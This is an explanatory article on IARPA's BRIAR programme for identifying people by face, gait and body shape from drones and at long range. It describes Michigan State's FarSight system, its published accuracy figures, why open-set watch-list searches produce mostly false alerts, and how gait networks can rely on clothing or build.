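IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the armed forces. It took up the problem again in December 2020 with a call for proposals, IARPA's *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) Program* (2020). The call lists four missions: counterterrorism, protecting critical infrastructure and transport facilities, protecting military forces, and border security. It does not list identifying targets for attack, although counterterrorism and force protection are broad enough to include it. The trade publication Biometric Update suggested in *Sprawling US intel project to improve long distance biometrics on college campus* that snipers could use the technology.

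IARPA described an existing need to identify people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from cameras looking down at 20 degrees or more. It asked for systems that would work at 1,000 metres and at angles of 50 degrees. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, describes identifying people in aerial footage as very challenging even for humans.

IARPA assumed a camera powerful enough that a person 1,000 metres away would still appear about 200 pixels tall, five times the height of the watchtower figure, with a face about 20 pixels wide. At that size, the knee bent by 28 degrees in the earlier example would lie about twelve pixels forward of the line from hip to ankle, instead of two and a half, so an error of two pixels would matter much less.

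Turbulent air is the bigger obstacle. Pockets of warm and cool air bend light by different amounts, so over a long path the parts of an image shift and blur separately, and differently in each frame. The leg of someone standing still can appear to wobble. Physicists measure this turbulence with the refractive index structure constant, which describes how much the air's bending of light varies from place to place. In BRIAR footage it ranges from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴, according to *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, a thousandfold difference between the calmest and most turbulent air.

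A camera looking steeply down distorts a person's pose. If the man with the bent knee walks past a drone that films him from the side while looking down at 50 degrees, his forward movements keep their full size in the picture, but his height shrinks to about 64% (the cosine of 50 degrees). His thigh and shin look shorter while his knee sticks out just as far, so the bend appears to be 42 degrees instead of 28. A system that compares angles in the image would treat this as a different walk.

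The call also limited teams to visible light, which excludes the thermal and infrared cameras that armies use at night, and barred them from using outside signals such as a phone's location. The government did not film in snow, fog, heavy rain or high winds. Success at 1,000 metres would therefore be weak evidence that a system could identify people at 300 metres on a winter night.

### Teams, phases and targets

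BRIAR began in November 2021 and was to last 48 months. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees IARPA, named the participants in *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022). Seven teams were to build complete systems, three from universities (Michigan State, Houston and Southern California) and four from companies (Kitware, Systems & Technology Research, Intelligent Automation and Accenture Federal Services). Michigan State's share was a four-year, $12 million grant, according to Biometric Update's *MSU researchers develop whole-body biometric recognition system with $12M grant*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, NIST and a US Army research centre were to do the testing. ODNI named the Defense Department as an intended user alongside the intelligence agencies.

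Two further teams had narrower tasks, which Lars Ericson, then the programme's manager, described in *BRIAR Program Tackles Thorny Biometrics Challenges*, published by AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. Carnegie Mellon University worked on shrinking neural networks to run on small computers. General Electric Research, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how humans match people in degraded images, in case human methods could help design better networks.

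IARPA's call divided the work into three phases:

| | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe footage | 100–500 m, or a camera angle of 20–30° | Up to 1,000 m, or an angle of up to 50° | Long range and steep angle together |
| People in the probe | One | Up to three, partly hidden at times | Same, in more varied conditions |
| Gallery footage | Controlled recording | Partly controlled, such as a person in a hallway who is not cooperating | Unconstrained video of people who are not cooperating |
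| Computing | Up to five times slower than real time | Real time on a $10,000 computer | Also a lean version on a small onboard computer |
| Open-set target | FNIR 50% at FPIR 1%, gallery of 375 | FNIR 20% at FPIR 1%, gallery of 750 | FNIR 20% at FPIR 0.3%, gallery of 1,000 |

The row on gallery footage matters most for civil liberties. In Phase 1, the people in the gallery have posed for the camera. By Phase 3, the gallery comes from video of people who are not cooperating, filmed at what IARPA calls small to medium range, where small range alone extends to 100 metres. A system that worked under those conditions could put people on file without their knowing they had been recorded.

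The final accuracy target for open-set search is demanding. By the formula given earlier, an FPIR of 0.3% with 1,000 people in the gallery requires a false match rate of about three in a million per comparison, some 33 times stricter than the one in ten thousand that IARPA allows for one-to-one verification. Even so, a system that met the open-set target would miss one in five of the people it was looking for and wrongly match three of every thousand people not in the gallery.

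Phase 3 also required a version that could run on the platform itself, at 15 frames a second on hardware such as Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a computer module small enough for a drone. Ericson told AFCEA that this was because bandwidth and computing power are limited in the field. A drone that identifies people on board can send back a name instead of a stream of video. IARPA accepted lower accuracy from this version, which only had to meet the Phase 2 targets.

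### The volunteers, their clothes and their bodies

Almost no suitable footage existed when BRIAR began. In Nextgov's *IARPA Project Aims to Identify People from Drones* (2022), Ericson said that nobody would produce the data without government involvement. IARPA planned for the testing team to film at least 200 consenting volunteers about every six months, using fixed-wing drones, quadcopters, cameras on poles or buildings, and portable telephoto cameras. Research teams would also do their own filming. Biometric Update's *U of Nebraska prepares to do whole body biometric recognition* describes one such project, in which 200 volunteers were to stand and walk in lines and circles in an open field.

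The training data for FarSight, Michigan State's system, came from 3,194 people and included about 211,000 videos. Ethics boards reviewed the filming, and each team had to submit a plan for protecting the volunteers' personal data. But the contracts gave the government unlimited rights to the researchers' collections, so footage of people who had volunteered for research could end up being used well beyond it.

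Each volunteer had to appear in at least two sets of clothes, because IARPA wanted recognition that did not depend on clothing. Ericson told Nextgov that the aim was to extract "a true biometric signature". Two outfits are enough to expose a system that recognises people by the colour of a shirt, but they are a weaker test of one that relies on seeing the outline of the legs, unless one of the outfits hides it. From Phase 2 onwards, IARPA asked teams to handle long coats, among other things that can partly hide a body.

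Ericson said that equal accuracy across demographic groups and body shapes was an explicit goal. IARPA asked for a diverse range of volunteers and promised to measure performance across groups. But the numerical targets are averages over everyone in the test, so a team could meet them with a system that worked badly for older women or very heavy men if it did well enough on everyone else. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* likewise reports FarSight's accuracy for all test subjects together. Volunteers at American universities and test sites probably also differ in build, dress and gait from many of the people a border or force-protection system would film.

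### FarSight

FarSight is the best-documented system from BRIAR. Researchers at Michigan State built it with colleagues at Purdue, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin. It has four modules.

The first part of FarSight finds and follows people. One detector draws boxes around bodies and faces, but it sometimes mistakes traffic cones for people, so FarSight keeps a box only if a second detector confirms it. A tracker then links each person's boxes across frames. Because standard trackers often swap two people's labels when one walks in front of the other, FarSight stores small image patches of each person it is following. When someone reappears, it compares the new patch with the stored ones and assigns the label of the closest match, or a new label if none is close enough.

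The second module corrects the effects of turbulence only in images of the face. The team trained it on simulated turbulence and set the strength by the ratio of the lens's width to r₀. Roughly, r₀ is the width beyond which a bigger lens stops giving a sharper picture. At a ratio of 10, the highest used, a lens resolves about as much detail as one a tenth as wide.

Repair software can invent facial features, and a sharp but invented face is worse than a blurred one. To guard against this, FarSight uses a small classifier to decide whether a repair is likely to help. It also trains the repair network together with a face recogniser, so that the network is penalised for changes that make the person harder to recognise. The gain was small. In one test, the share of genuine face pairs accepted rose from 62.9% to 64.1% at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The gait and body-shape networks use unrepaired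 video, even though turbulence distorts limbs as well as faces.

The third module computes three signatures. For the face, FarSight uses a transformer, a network that relates patches of an image to one another by attention. The transformer adjusts this attention according to the positions of the main facial landmarks, which helps when a face is tilted or badly cropped. For gait, FarSight uses BigGait, described earlier, which processes colour video without estimating a silhouette or skeleton. When distance or an obstruction makes the face unusable, gait is the most accurate of the three.

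The body-shape network is trained partly to produce features that agree with text labels. CLIP, an existing model that links images and text, labels each training picture with phrases from 16 opposing pairs, such as "muscular" and "slender" or "long torso" and "short torso". The network also trains on synthetic images of 3D bodies. Only the image network runs during a search, so FarSight never fits a 3D body to the person in the footage.

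The gait network's training also prepares it for searches among strangers. The triplet loss described earlier only compares distances with one another, but a watchtower system needs a single threshold that works for everybody. FarSight's developers therefore left some people out of the gallery in every training batch. The network loses marks if a person who is in the gallery scores below the strangers, if that person does not rank first, or if strangers score highly against anyone. The third penalty is a weighted average of the strangers' scores:

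penalty = Σ eˢ × s / Σ eˢ

where s is each stranger's similarity score. If two strangers score 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.5 but the penalty is 0.65, because the higher score counts for more. Training therefore concentrates on the strangers most likely to set off a false match.

The fourth module combines the three results. MHRGait++ gives silhouette and pose the same fixed weights for every clip, whereas FarSight estimates the quality of each probe and adjusts the weights accordingly. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a man's face is badly blurred, so his similarity to his own gallery entry is 0.3 for the face and 0.8 for gait and body. A stranger in the gallery scores 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights, the stranger ranks first, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the system rates the face at 0.2 for quality and gives the rest of the weight to gait and body, the right man ranks first,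 by 0.70 to 0.48. The real module learns several ways of combining the scores and uses the quality estimate to choose between them.

FarSight's three signatures take up about 43 kilobytes for each person, well under IARPA's limit of one megabyte. A gallery of a million people would need 43 gigabytes, which a phone could store. The system fell short on speed. It processed high-definition video at seven frames a second on workstation graphics processors, while IARPA wanted 30 from the main system and 15 from the lean version on a far weaker computer. FarSight's developers list lightweight designs for such hardware as future work.

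### BRIAR systems that model the body

Other BRIAR teams measured the body explicitly. Ericson told AFCEA that some fitted a dense mesh to the body and used its shape as a signature, while others measured arms and legs and how the joints moved. The University of Southern California group that built GaitRef, which uses silhouettes to steady the estimates of joint positions, was part of the programme. In 2023 it published ShARc, which combines silhouettes, skeletal motion and a fitted 3D body shape with a separate network for the person's general appearance.

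A 3D model is attractive for steep cameras because software that recovers the body's true position can undo the foreshortening that makes a 28-degree bend look like 42 degrees. But the software has to infer depth, and in poor footage the fitted body may drift towards an average one, removing the differences that identify people. BigGait avoids that problem, but clothes and hair can affect its results. FarSight's developers preferred that risk, and their system was one of the two that reached Phase 3.

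### What became of BRIAR

According to IARPA's fact sheet *BRIAR* (2025), only Michigan State and Systems & Technology Research remained as main contractors by June 2025. IARPA had planned its data collection assuming that two teams would reach the last phase. The programme's 48 months ended in November 2025. Its official page, IARPA's *BRIAR*, describes the work in the present tense and names no agency that has adopted the software. IARPA has meanwhile moved on to other work, and announced five new AI research programmes in April (IARPA, 2026).

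Adoption of BRIAR's technology would not be surprising. IARPA exists to pass technology to the intelligence agencies, and its *BRIAR Proposers Day Briefing* reports that 70% of its completed research moves to government partners. That figure is an average over all IARPA programmes from before BRIAR started, so it is weak evidence about BRIAR itself. Intelligence agencies also rarely announce which tools they use.

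### What armed forces have tested and fielded

Outside tests of the BRIAR systems do not reach the programme's hardest conditions. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) describes an evaluation of five systems on scenarios modelled on intelligence missions, with ranges of up to 500 metres and camera angles of up to 30 degrees, the limits for Phase 1. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* also tested software on degraded video, including footage from 300 metres or more. FarSight took part, but FIVE is a test of face recognition, and its gallery held one frontal photograph of each person, which contains no information about gait.

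The equipment US forces are known to have fielded works at much closer range. Terrill (2026) reports in *SOCOM begins fielding new battlefield biometrics system* that US Special Operations Command has started to issue Identifi, a mobile app made by the Montana company Reveal Technology. It collects fingerprints, faces, irises and voices, and checks them against the Defense Department's biometric database. The command has made it a programme of record, meaning an established purchase with its own place in the budget, and planned to distribute it more widely during the fiscal year.

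Identifi's fingerprint and iris checks work only within arm's reach, and it does not use gait, so it mainly suits soldiers who have already stopped somebody. BRIAR, by contrast, was meant to identify people whom nobody has approached.

Other armed forces have used face recognition in the field. In November 2021 The Washington Post described Blue Wolf, a phone application that Israeli soldiers in the West Bank used to photograph Palestinians and match their faces against a military database. The chief executive of the American company Clearview AI told Reuters that Ukraine's defence ministry began using its face search engine in March 2022. In China, Watrix's gait software was already in use by 2018, but by police in Beijing and Shanghai, according to the Associated Press.

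## How accurate the systems are when searching among strangers

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* reports that when the face is unusable, FarSight ranks the right person among its 20 best matches in 91.0% of searches, a measure of how well it narrows the candidates. Picking somebody out of a passing crowd requires the software to raise alerts instead. On the same footage, with the threshold set to wrongly match 1% of strangers, it misses 69.3% of the people it should find.

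### FarSight's 2025 test

The probe footage shows 424 BRIAR volunteers, filmed from long range or steep angles, in some cases by drones. It contains 1,619 tracks, and each track is one search. The protocol splits the volunteers between two galleries, so each volunteer is on file in one and a stranger in the other. It also puts nearly all of the 675 distractors, people who never appear in the probe footage, in both galleries, which brings one to 883 people and the other to 884.

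FarSight's developers report separate results for clips with a visible face, where the head is at least 20 pixels high, and clips where the face is hidden, too blurred or otherwise unusable. In each pair of figures in the table below, the one for unusable faces comes first.

| Evidence used | Right person in the top 20 | Missed in open-set search (FNIR at 1% FPIR) | Genuine pairs accepted one-to-one (TAR at 0.1% FAR) |
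|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% / 80.0% | 82.5% / 57.1% | 30.7% / 66.4% |
| Gait | 90.6% / 93.2% | 78.3% / 75.9% | 61.2% / 66.3% |
| Body shape | 79.1% / 82.9% | 86.6% / 83.1% | 47.8% / 55.4% |
| All three | 91.0% / 95.5% | 69.3% / 44.9% | 65.0% / 83.1% |

Face recognition alone still put the right person in the top 20 in 42.9% of those searches, compared with about 2% for guessing, so "unusable" is a little too strong. *A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025), which uses the same two conditions, describes these clips as showing faces from the side or from long distances. A man with his face fully covered would probably be harder to find than one would expect from the 69.3% figure. The gait row, with 90.6% in the top 20 and 78.3% missed, is the better guide to that case.

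The best trait also depends on the task. When faces are visible, gait is better than the face at producing a shortlist (93.2% against 80.0%) but much worse at raising alerts (it misses 75.9%, against 57.1% for the face). This is probably because nearly every clip gives some evidence of how a person walks, but many people walk alike. A bad clip of a face gives almost no evidence, but a good one gives the right person a much higher score than any stranger.

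### Why a good shortlist can make a poor alarm

A ranking compares scores within one search, but a threshold has to work across all searches. Suppose, with invented scores, that a man on file passes the watchtower in poor light. His own gallery entry scores 0.62 and the next best scores 0.55, so the correct entry ranks first. An hour later, a shepherd who is not on file passes in good light and scores 0.70 against a man of similar build. A threshold of 0.60 identifies the first man correctly but misidentifies the shepherd, while a threshold of 0.75 returns no match for either. The top-20 test counts the first search as a success but omits the second, because a closed-set test includes only searches for people on file.

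In their illustrated examples, FarSight's developers set the match threshold at 0.79 for one-to-one checks, which accepts 0.1% of pairs of recordings from different people, and at 1.16 for open-set searches. The search threshold is higher because, by the formula given earlier, an FPIR of 1% against 883 people requires a false match rate of about one in 88,000 per comparison, about 88 times lower than in the one-to-one check. If operators used the one-to-one threshold for searches, each stranger would produce 0.88 false matches on average.

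The top-20 shortlist narrows 883 people to 2.3% of them, which is useful, but at least 19 of the 20 names are wrong. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who helps run NIST's face tests, distinguishes two uses of face recognition. In an "investigation", the threshold is zero, and the software always returns candidates for a person to review. In "lights out" identification, the software decides that the top candidate is the right one if the score clears a threshold. FarSight began as a tool for investigations. Liu, Ashbaugh and colleagues (2023), in *FarSight*, describe its output as a candidate list.

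A 20-name shortlist suits an analyst who has one important clip, good reason to think the person is on file, and an independent way to check the names, such as records of where those people were that day. Looking at the footage again is a weak check, since people are also poor at recognising distant figures. Shortlists are impractical for crowds, because 10,000 passers-by would produce 200,000 names to check.

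Researchers have mostly neglected open-set search, the harder problem. FarSight's developers note that most earlier work on whole-body recognition covered only closed-set searches. Even for faces, according to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (2026), open-set identification has had little dedicated study and has no standard protocol. The paper proposes replacing the score threshold with a test of whether searches agree on the top-ranked identity. The test would be worth trying on gait, where score thresholds do badly.

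### Gains since 2023

The developers also ran the 2023 version of FarSight on the new test. In their summary, they report gains over that version of 34.1 percentage points in verification, 17.8 in top-20 accuracy and 34.3 in open-set search, but the first figure is for clips with unusable faces and the other two are for clips with visible ones. When faces were unusable, verification rose from 30.9% to 65.0%, top-20 accuracy rose from 62.0% to 91.0%, and the share of people missed in open-set search fell from 91.1% to 69.3%, a gain of 21.8 points rather than 34.3.

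Gait recognition improved most, thanks to the switch to BigGait. When faces were unusable, the 2023 gait module matched 2.4% of the people it should have found, hardly more than the 1% of strangers it matched by mistake. The BigGait module matches 21.7%.

Further gains in top-20 accuracy may do little to reduce misses in open-set search. On an earlier, smaller version of the test, with faces visible, a system using gait alone ranked the right person in the top 20 in 98.7% of searches but still had a miss rate of 77.4% in open-set search. The training with strangers described in the previous section had lowered that miss rate from 79.7% and left the top-20 figure unchanged.

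The problem also remains with a smaller gallery. The developers retrained FarSight on 228 people whose footage other researchers can obtain, then tested it on 109 others plus 111 distractors. With faces visible, the system put the right person in the top 5 in 96.6% of searches, but in open-set search it missed 39.6% of the people it should have found. The top 5 of 220 people is about the same share of the gallery as the top 20 of 883.

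### NIST's test on BRIAR footage

FarSight's developers also cite results from NIST's Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE). At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, FarSight missed 32% of the people it should have found. The system from Systems & Technology Research, the other team in BRIAR's last phase, missed 54%. Two commercial systems, listed as Azumane-2 and Sugawara-2, missed 53% and 66%.

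The 2025 slides by Hom, Grother and Ngan, *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, list body and gait recognition as outside FIVE's scope and label the long-range results "Face Included". Neither BRIAR team is among the 11 developers named as participants. The BRIAR scores seem to come from a parallel exercise. In *Biometric Recognition*, a 2026 talk on FarSight, Xiaoming Liu credits the scores to a NIST presentation at a BRIAR meeting in February 2025 and says that the footage was sequestered (withheld from the teams by NIST).

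Accounts differ on what FarSight's gallery contained, and so on whether the system used only faces. The developers state that the gallery held one frontal photograph per person, in which case 32% is almost entirely a face score. Hom and colleagues describe a gallery with some mixture of photographs and video for each person. In that case, FarSight could have used gait and build while its rivals had only the face, and part of its 21-point lead over the better commercial system would come from the extra evidence. The developers' account is likelier, because they were describing their own result. On either account, the 32% figure does not measure how well gait works alone.

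It also does not show that FarSight is more accurate when NIST tests it than when its developers do, because the NIST galleries averaged 559 people instead of 883 and, according to the developers, include sharp, mugshot-like pictures that often raise scores.

Distance greatly affects even face recognition. Hom and colleagues report that the best algorithm in 2015 missed 35% of the people in footage of an airport concourse when searching a gallery of 48,000, and that the best in 2024 missed 5%. Both used a threshold that allowed ten false positives in 48 hours of video. But when NIST filmed cooperative volunteers through a long lens, with a gallery of the same size, recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence and fell off significantly from 650 metres.

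NIST planned to publish the full FIVE report by the third quarter of 2025, but the evaluation's page still did not list it in May 2026. BRIAR's testers have moved to a larger benchmark. *CVPR 2026 Biometrics Workshop* (2026), the Computer Vision Foundation's list of papers from a June meeting, includes a paper on six BRIAR collections, while FarSight's developers used five. Liu also lists newer components, including a successor to BigGait and an AI agent that chooses which recognisers to run on each clip. The 2025 scores therefore probably understate what his group's software can do now.

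### Ten wanted people among ten thousand

How far an operator can trust an alert depends on both the error rates per search and the share of passers-by who are on the watch list. NIST notes that this share, the prior probability, differs from one use to another.

Suppose that 10,000 people pass the watchtower, that ten of them are on the list, and that FarSight performs as it did in the test with faces unusable. It misses 69.3% of the ten, which leaves about 3 correct alerts. It wrongly matches 1% of the other 9,990, which makes about 100 wrong ones. Of 103 alerts, 3 are right. In general, if p is the share of passers-by who are on the list,

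share of alerts that are right = p(1 − FNIR) / [p(1 − FNIR) + (1 − p) × FPIR]

When p is 0.001, this comes to 0.000307 / (0.000307 + 0.00999), or about 3%. The table below varies each number. The rates marked "assumed" are invented, because FarSight's developers published open-set results only at an FPIR of 1%.

| On the list, of 10,000 | Missed (FNIR) | Strangers matched (FPIR) | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share right |
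|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.3%, FarSight, faces unusable | 1% | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 44.9%, FarSight, faces visible | 1% | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 10 | 78.3%, gait alone, faces unusable | 1% | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 | 69.3% | 1% | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 69.3% | 1% | 31 | 99 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 69.3% | 1% | 307 | 90 | 77% |
| 10 | 50%, assumed | 5%, assumed | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 10 | 85%, assumed | 0.1%, assumed | 1.5 | 10 | 13% |
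| 10 | 20%, IARPA's final target | 0.3% | 8 | 30 | 21% |

How often alerts are right depends more on the share of wanted people in the crowd than on the recogniser. Half the alerts are right only when about one passer-by in 32 is on the list. That could happen at the staff gate of a base, where the staff are on the list and a match means somebody may come in, but it seems very unlikely on open ground. A stricter threshold helps, but with ten wanted people in the crowd, the FPIR would have to fall to 0.03%, with no rise in misses, for half the alerts to be right. Even a system that met IARPA's final target would raise about four wrong alerts for every right one.

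An alert still raises the chance that a given passer-by is on the list from 0.1% to 3%, which may justify pointing a better camera at him but not, by itself, much more. The absence of an alert means very little, because seven of the ten wanted people walk past unnoticed. Somebody who sets off no alert has a 0.07% chance of being on the list, down from 0.1%.

### Why the test rates may not hold elsewhere

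These calculations assume that the rates from the test would apply at the watchtower. Nothing in the test shows that they would.

To report FarSight's FNIR at an FPIR of 1%, testers find the threshold afterward, by checking which score 1% of the strangers in the test exceed. An operator at a new site must choose a threshold before knowing how the local strangers will score. Hom and colleagues list the ability to hit a chosen false positive rate as a separate goal of FIVE. Even at the original site, the threshold is a rough estimate. If each of the 1,619 tracks supplies one search by a stranger, 1% of them is 16 false matches, and a count of 16 can easily vary by four or more by chance. At IARPA's final target of 0.3%, the same footage would yield about five false matches.

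Poor footage can produce false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that scores high against a different person's, and a false match rate that rises as the head turns away from the camera. At one fixed threshold, the false match rates he highlights for a single face algorithm range from one in 24,000 to about one in 1,600, depending on where the two men being compared were born. Gait software may behave differently, but an operator who assumed a constant false match rate would be taking a risk. BRIAR's testers warn in *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* that test data often fail to match the conditions of real use. Clothing, viewpoint and unfamiliar footage, which the next section examines, add to the uncertainty.

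At a fixed threshold, a larger gallery also produces more wrong alerts. If FarSight's gallery grew from 883 people to 10,000, the formula gives an FPIR of about 11%, and the watchtower would raise some 1,100 wrong alerts instead of 100. Operators could tighten the threshold to get back to 1%, but the published results do not show how many more wanted people FarSight would then miss. Face recognition can still work in enormous galleries when the photographs are good. Grother put his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people, and 2026 algorithms ranked it first for a picture taken ten years later with his head turned 90 degrees. No published BRIAR score for gait covers a gallery of even 1,000 people.

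By the same arithmetic, shorter lists produce fewer wrong alerts. With 50 people in the gallery and the threshold unchanged, the FPIR would be about 0.06%, and 10,000 passers-by would set off about 6 wrong alerts alongside the 3 right ones. This makes force protection against a few known suspects the most plausible use of the technology.

That case still depends on good recordings of the suspects, and the test galleries had unusually many of each person. They contained about 99,000 photographs and 12,000 video tracks of 1,099 people, roughly 90 photographs and 11 tracks each, taken indoors from several sides. A watch list might hold one checkpoint clip of each suspect. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) summarises studies of face search in which enrolling several images of each person consistently reduced false matches.

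The 1% also applies to a single search, and a person who stays in the area can be searched many times. Trackers lose people behind walls and start again, and each new track is another search. If ten tracks of one shepherd were independent, his chance of setting off at least one false alert would be 9.6%. The true figure would be lower, because he has the same build and walk in every track. But it would be much higher for a shepherd who resembles somebody on the list, and he may walk past every day.

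## What the signature depends on and when recognition fails

False matches mostly affect people who resemble somebody on the watch list, and that resemblance depends on what the recogniser has learned to measure. A video of someone walking shows their clothes, build and movement. Training rewards a network for telling people apart by any of these, so a system intended to recognise people by their walk may rely on their clothes instead.

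Take the lorry driver whom a checkpoint camera filmed last week. He might pass the watchtower in a new coat. His brother, who has the same build, might pass instead. Or the driver might come back limping after a knee injury. Each case is hard for a different kind of recogniser:

| The recogniser relies on | New coat | Brother of the same build | Knee injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Misses the driver | Rejects the brother, unless the two dress alike | Finds the driver, if he has not changed clothes |
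| Build | Finds the driver, unless the coat hides his outline | Matches the brother by mistake | Finds the driver |
| Movement | Finds the driver, if the software can locate his joints under the coat | Rejects the brother, if the two walk differently | May miss the driver |

### Clothes, build and movement

*Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) notes that clothing is an easy cue for re-identification models to learn. *Language-Guided and Motion-Aware Gait Representation for Generalizable Recognition* (2026) warns that clothing and other features unrelated to gait can dominate what even networks designed for gait learn.

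Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, measured how strong this tendency is. They used basketball free throws instead of walking because every player goes through the same routine. They collected 4,583 clips of 120 professional players and prepared each clip as colour video with the background removed, as silhouettes and as skeletons. They then trained networks on each version to identify the player.

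When players wore the same jerseys in the training and test clips, one network tested by Lei and colleagues named the right player 98.6% of the time from colour video, 98.4% from silhouettes and 97.8% from skeletons. When each player's test jerseys differed from his training jerseys, accuracy fell to 5.3% for colour video, 89.1% for silhouettes and 94.0% for skeletons. Guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. With colour video, the network had mostly learned the jerseys, even though the players' faces had not changed and the clips showed the same movements as the silhouettes and skeletons.

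Colour identified players more accurately when Lei and colleagues compared signatures with each other, as a search does, than when the model chose from 120 names. In the search-style test, the nearest clip showed the right player 84.9% of the time, compared with 96.3% for skeletons. But both clips in each comparison came from the test footage, so a player could be wearing the same jersey in both.

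Removing clothing from the images leaves build and movement, which are harder to separate. Lei and colleagues blurred the edges of the silhouettes, and accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%. They conclude that the networks recognise how a player shoots rather than his fixed shape. The argument is weak because a blurred outline still shows whether someone is broad or narrow.

Another of their tests suggests that build and posture matter a lot. A network that saw only a silhouette from the first frame of each clip named the right player 77.2% of the time. A single frame contains no movement, so the network must have used the player's build or the way he stood. Accuracy rose to 90.4% when the network saw several frames as unconnected stills, and networks that processed the frames in order reached between 95.5% and 98.4%. Movement therefore helps, but a still outline is usually enough to identify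 the player. Walking may differ, since a free throw is a rehearsed routine.

The evidence on walking is similar. Duan and colleagues tested MHRGait, a recogniser that uses the joint controls of a digital puppet, without the component that relates neighbouring frames. Accuracy on the outdoor collection SUSTech1K fell only from 67.8% to 65.6%. The reduced version still kept the highest value of each feature over the whole clip, so it could register a knee's maximum bend, but it had no information about the order or speed of the poses. Most of MHRGait's accuracy therefore comes from the poses a person passes through, and only a little from their timing.

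Networks that match people by their bodies also learn about build without being explicitly trained to. *AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the mutual information between the internal features of three such networks and various attributes, using BRIAR footage of 2,077 people. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are unrelated. The final signature shared the most information with body mass index (weight divided by height squared), followed by the camera's vertical angle, the person's sex and the direction they faced. These networks match general appearance rather than gait, so the ranking may not hold for a pose recogniser that leaves out body size.

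Some developers deliberately use body build to identify people. *Human Body Model Based ID using Shape and Pose Parameters*, from the research institute SRI, argues that many body measurements stay reasonably constant across clothing, camera angle and distance. Its network does significantly better on BRIAR footage when its training includes the shape and pose of a fitted 3D body. This is a sensible way to find the driver in his new coat or with his injured knee, but it makes his brother harder to rule out.

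Neither silhouettes nor skeletons are well suited to telling the brothers apart. *Explicit Time-Frequency Dynamics for Skeleton-Based Gait Recognition* (2026) notes that silhouettes lose the fine visual cues that separate similar builds, while skeleton methods typically make too little use of movement. Benchmark scores are averaged over everyone in the test, so they do not show how often a system confuses two people of the same build.

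The effect of an injured knee is harder to assess, because none of the four collections in the next table lists injury among its conditions. It would probably reduce MHRGait's accuracy more than a silhouette system's, since the bend of the knee is one of MHRGait's direct inputs.

### Benchmark scores in July 2026

Duan and colleagues tested recognition from pose (MHRGait), from silhouettes (DeepGaitV2) and from both together (MHRGait++) on four collections of walking videos. The table gives Rank-1 accuracy in closed-set searches.

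| Collection and condition | Pose | Silhouettes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B*, normal walking | 97.2% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| CASIA-B*, carrying a bag | 84.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| CASIA-B*, change of clothes | 81.0% | 78.6% | 89.4% |
| CCPG, full change of clothes | 64.9% | 78.6% | 87.1% |
| SUSTech1K, all conditions | 67.8% | 82.3% | 90.6% |
| SUSTech1K, change of clothes | not reported | 53.4% | 71.8% |
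| SUSTech1K, night | not reported | 28.8% | 57.2% |
| CCGR-MINI, all conditions | 10.9% | 39.4% | 41.6% |

CASIA-B* is a version of the laboratory dataset CASIA-B with newly extracted silhouettes. It has 124 people filmed from 11 angles, 50 of whom are in the test set. CCPG has 200 people recorded in many outfits, indoors and outdoors. SUSTech1K has 1,050 people recorded under eight conditions, including carrying umbrellas, wearing uniforms and walking in the dark.

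CCGR-MINI covers 970 people and combines changes in clothing, load, walking speed, ground and camera angle. Its 53 conditions and 33 viewpoints make 1,749 possible combinations, but it has only about 49 clips per person, so the probe and the correct gallery clip usually differ in several ways at once. MHRGait ranks the right person first in only 10.9% of searches, though that is still far better than guessing. Adding pose to silhouettes improves accuracy by only about two points on this dataset.

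A high laboratory score is a poor guide to performance on other datasets. GaitTR, the attention-based skeleton recogniser, averages 90.2% over the three conditions of CASIA-B*, compared with 87.5% for MHRGait, but scores 30.8% on SUSTech1K. Lin and colleagues describe a similar drop for silhouette recognisers that do well indoors.

Silhouette systems can do well on large outdoor collections. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% on GREW, which has 26,345 people. The paper describes changes of clothing as an unsolved problem, because a coat or skirt changes the apparent width of the body. Its network treats this as a change of scale, and a tilted camera as a rotation, and is designed to produce the same signature despite both.

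The night result is the strongest evidence for adding pose. Darkness breaks silhouettes into fragments, but in Duan and colleagues' examples the estimated pose is still recognisable as a walking body. SkeletonGait++, an older system that combines silhouettes with drawn skeletons, reaches 47.5% at night, so the benefit does not depend on one design. But part of MHRGait++'s gain may come from SAM 3, the newer model that finds the person before the pose is estimated. Extracting the silhouettes with SAM 3 as well would show how much. Even with pose, MHRGait++ ranks the wrong person first in 43% of night searches.

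### Footage from somewhere else

All of these systems trained on the same collection that they were tested on, though on different people. An agency setting up a watchtower would rarely have such footage from its own site. A cross-dataset test comes closer to its position. Duan and colleagues trained each system on CCPG and then tested it on the other collections without further training:

| Recogniser | Input | SUSTech1K, trained there | SUSTech1K, trained on CCPG | CASIA-B*, trained there | CASIA-B*, trained on CCPG |
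|---|---|---|---|---|---|
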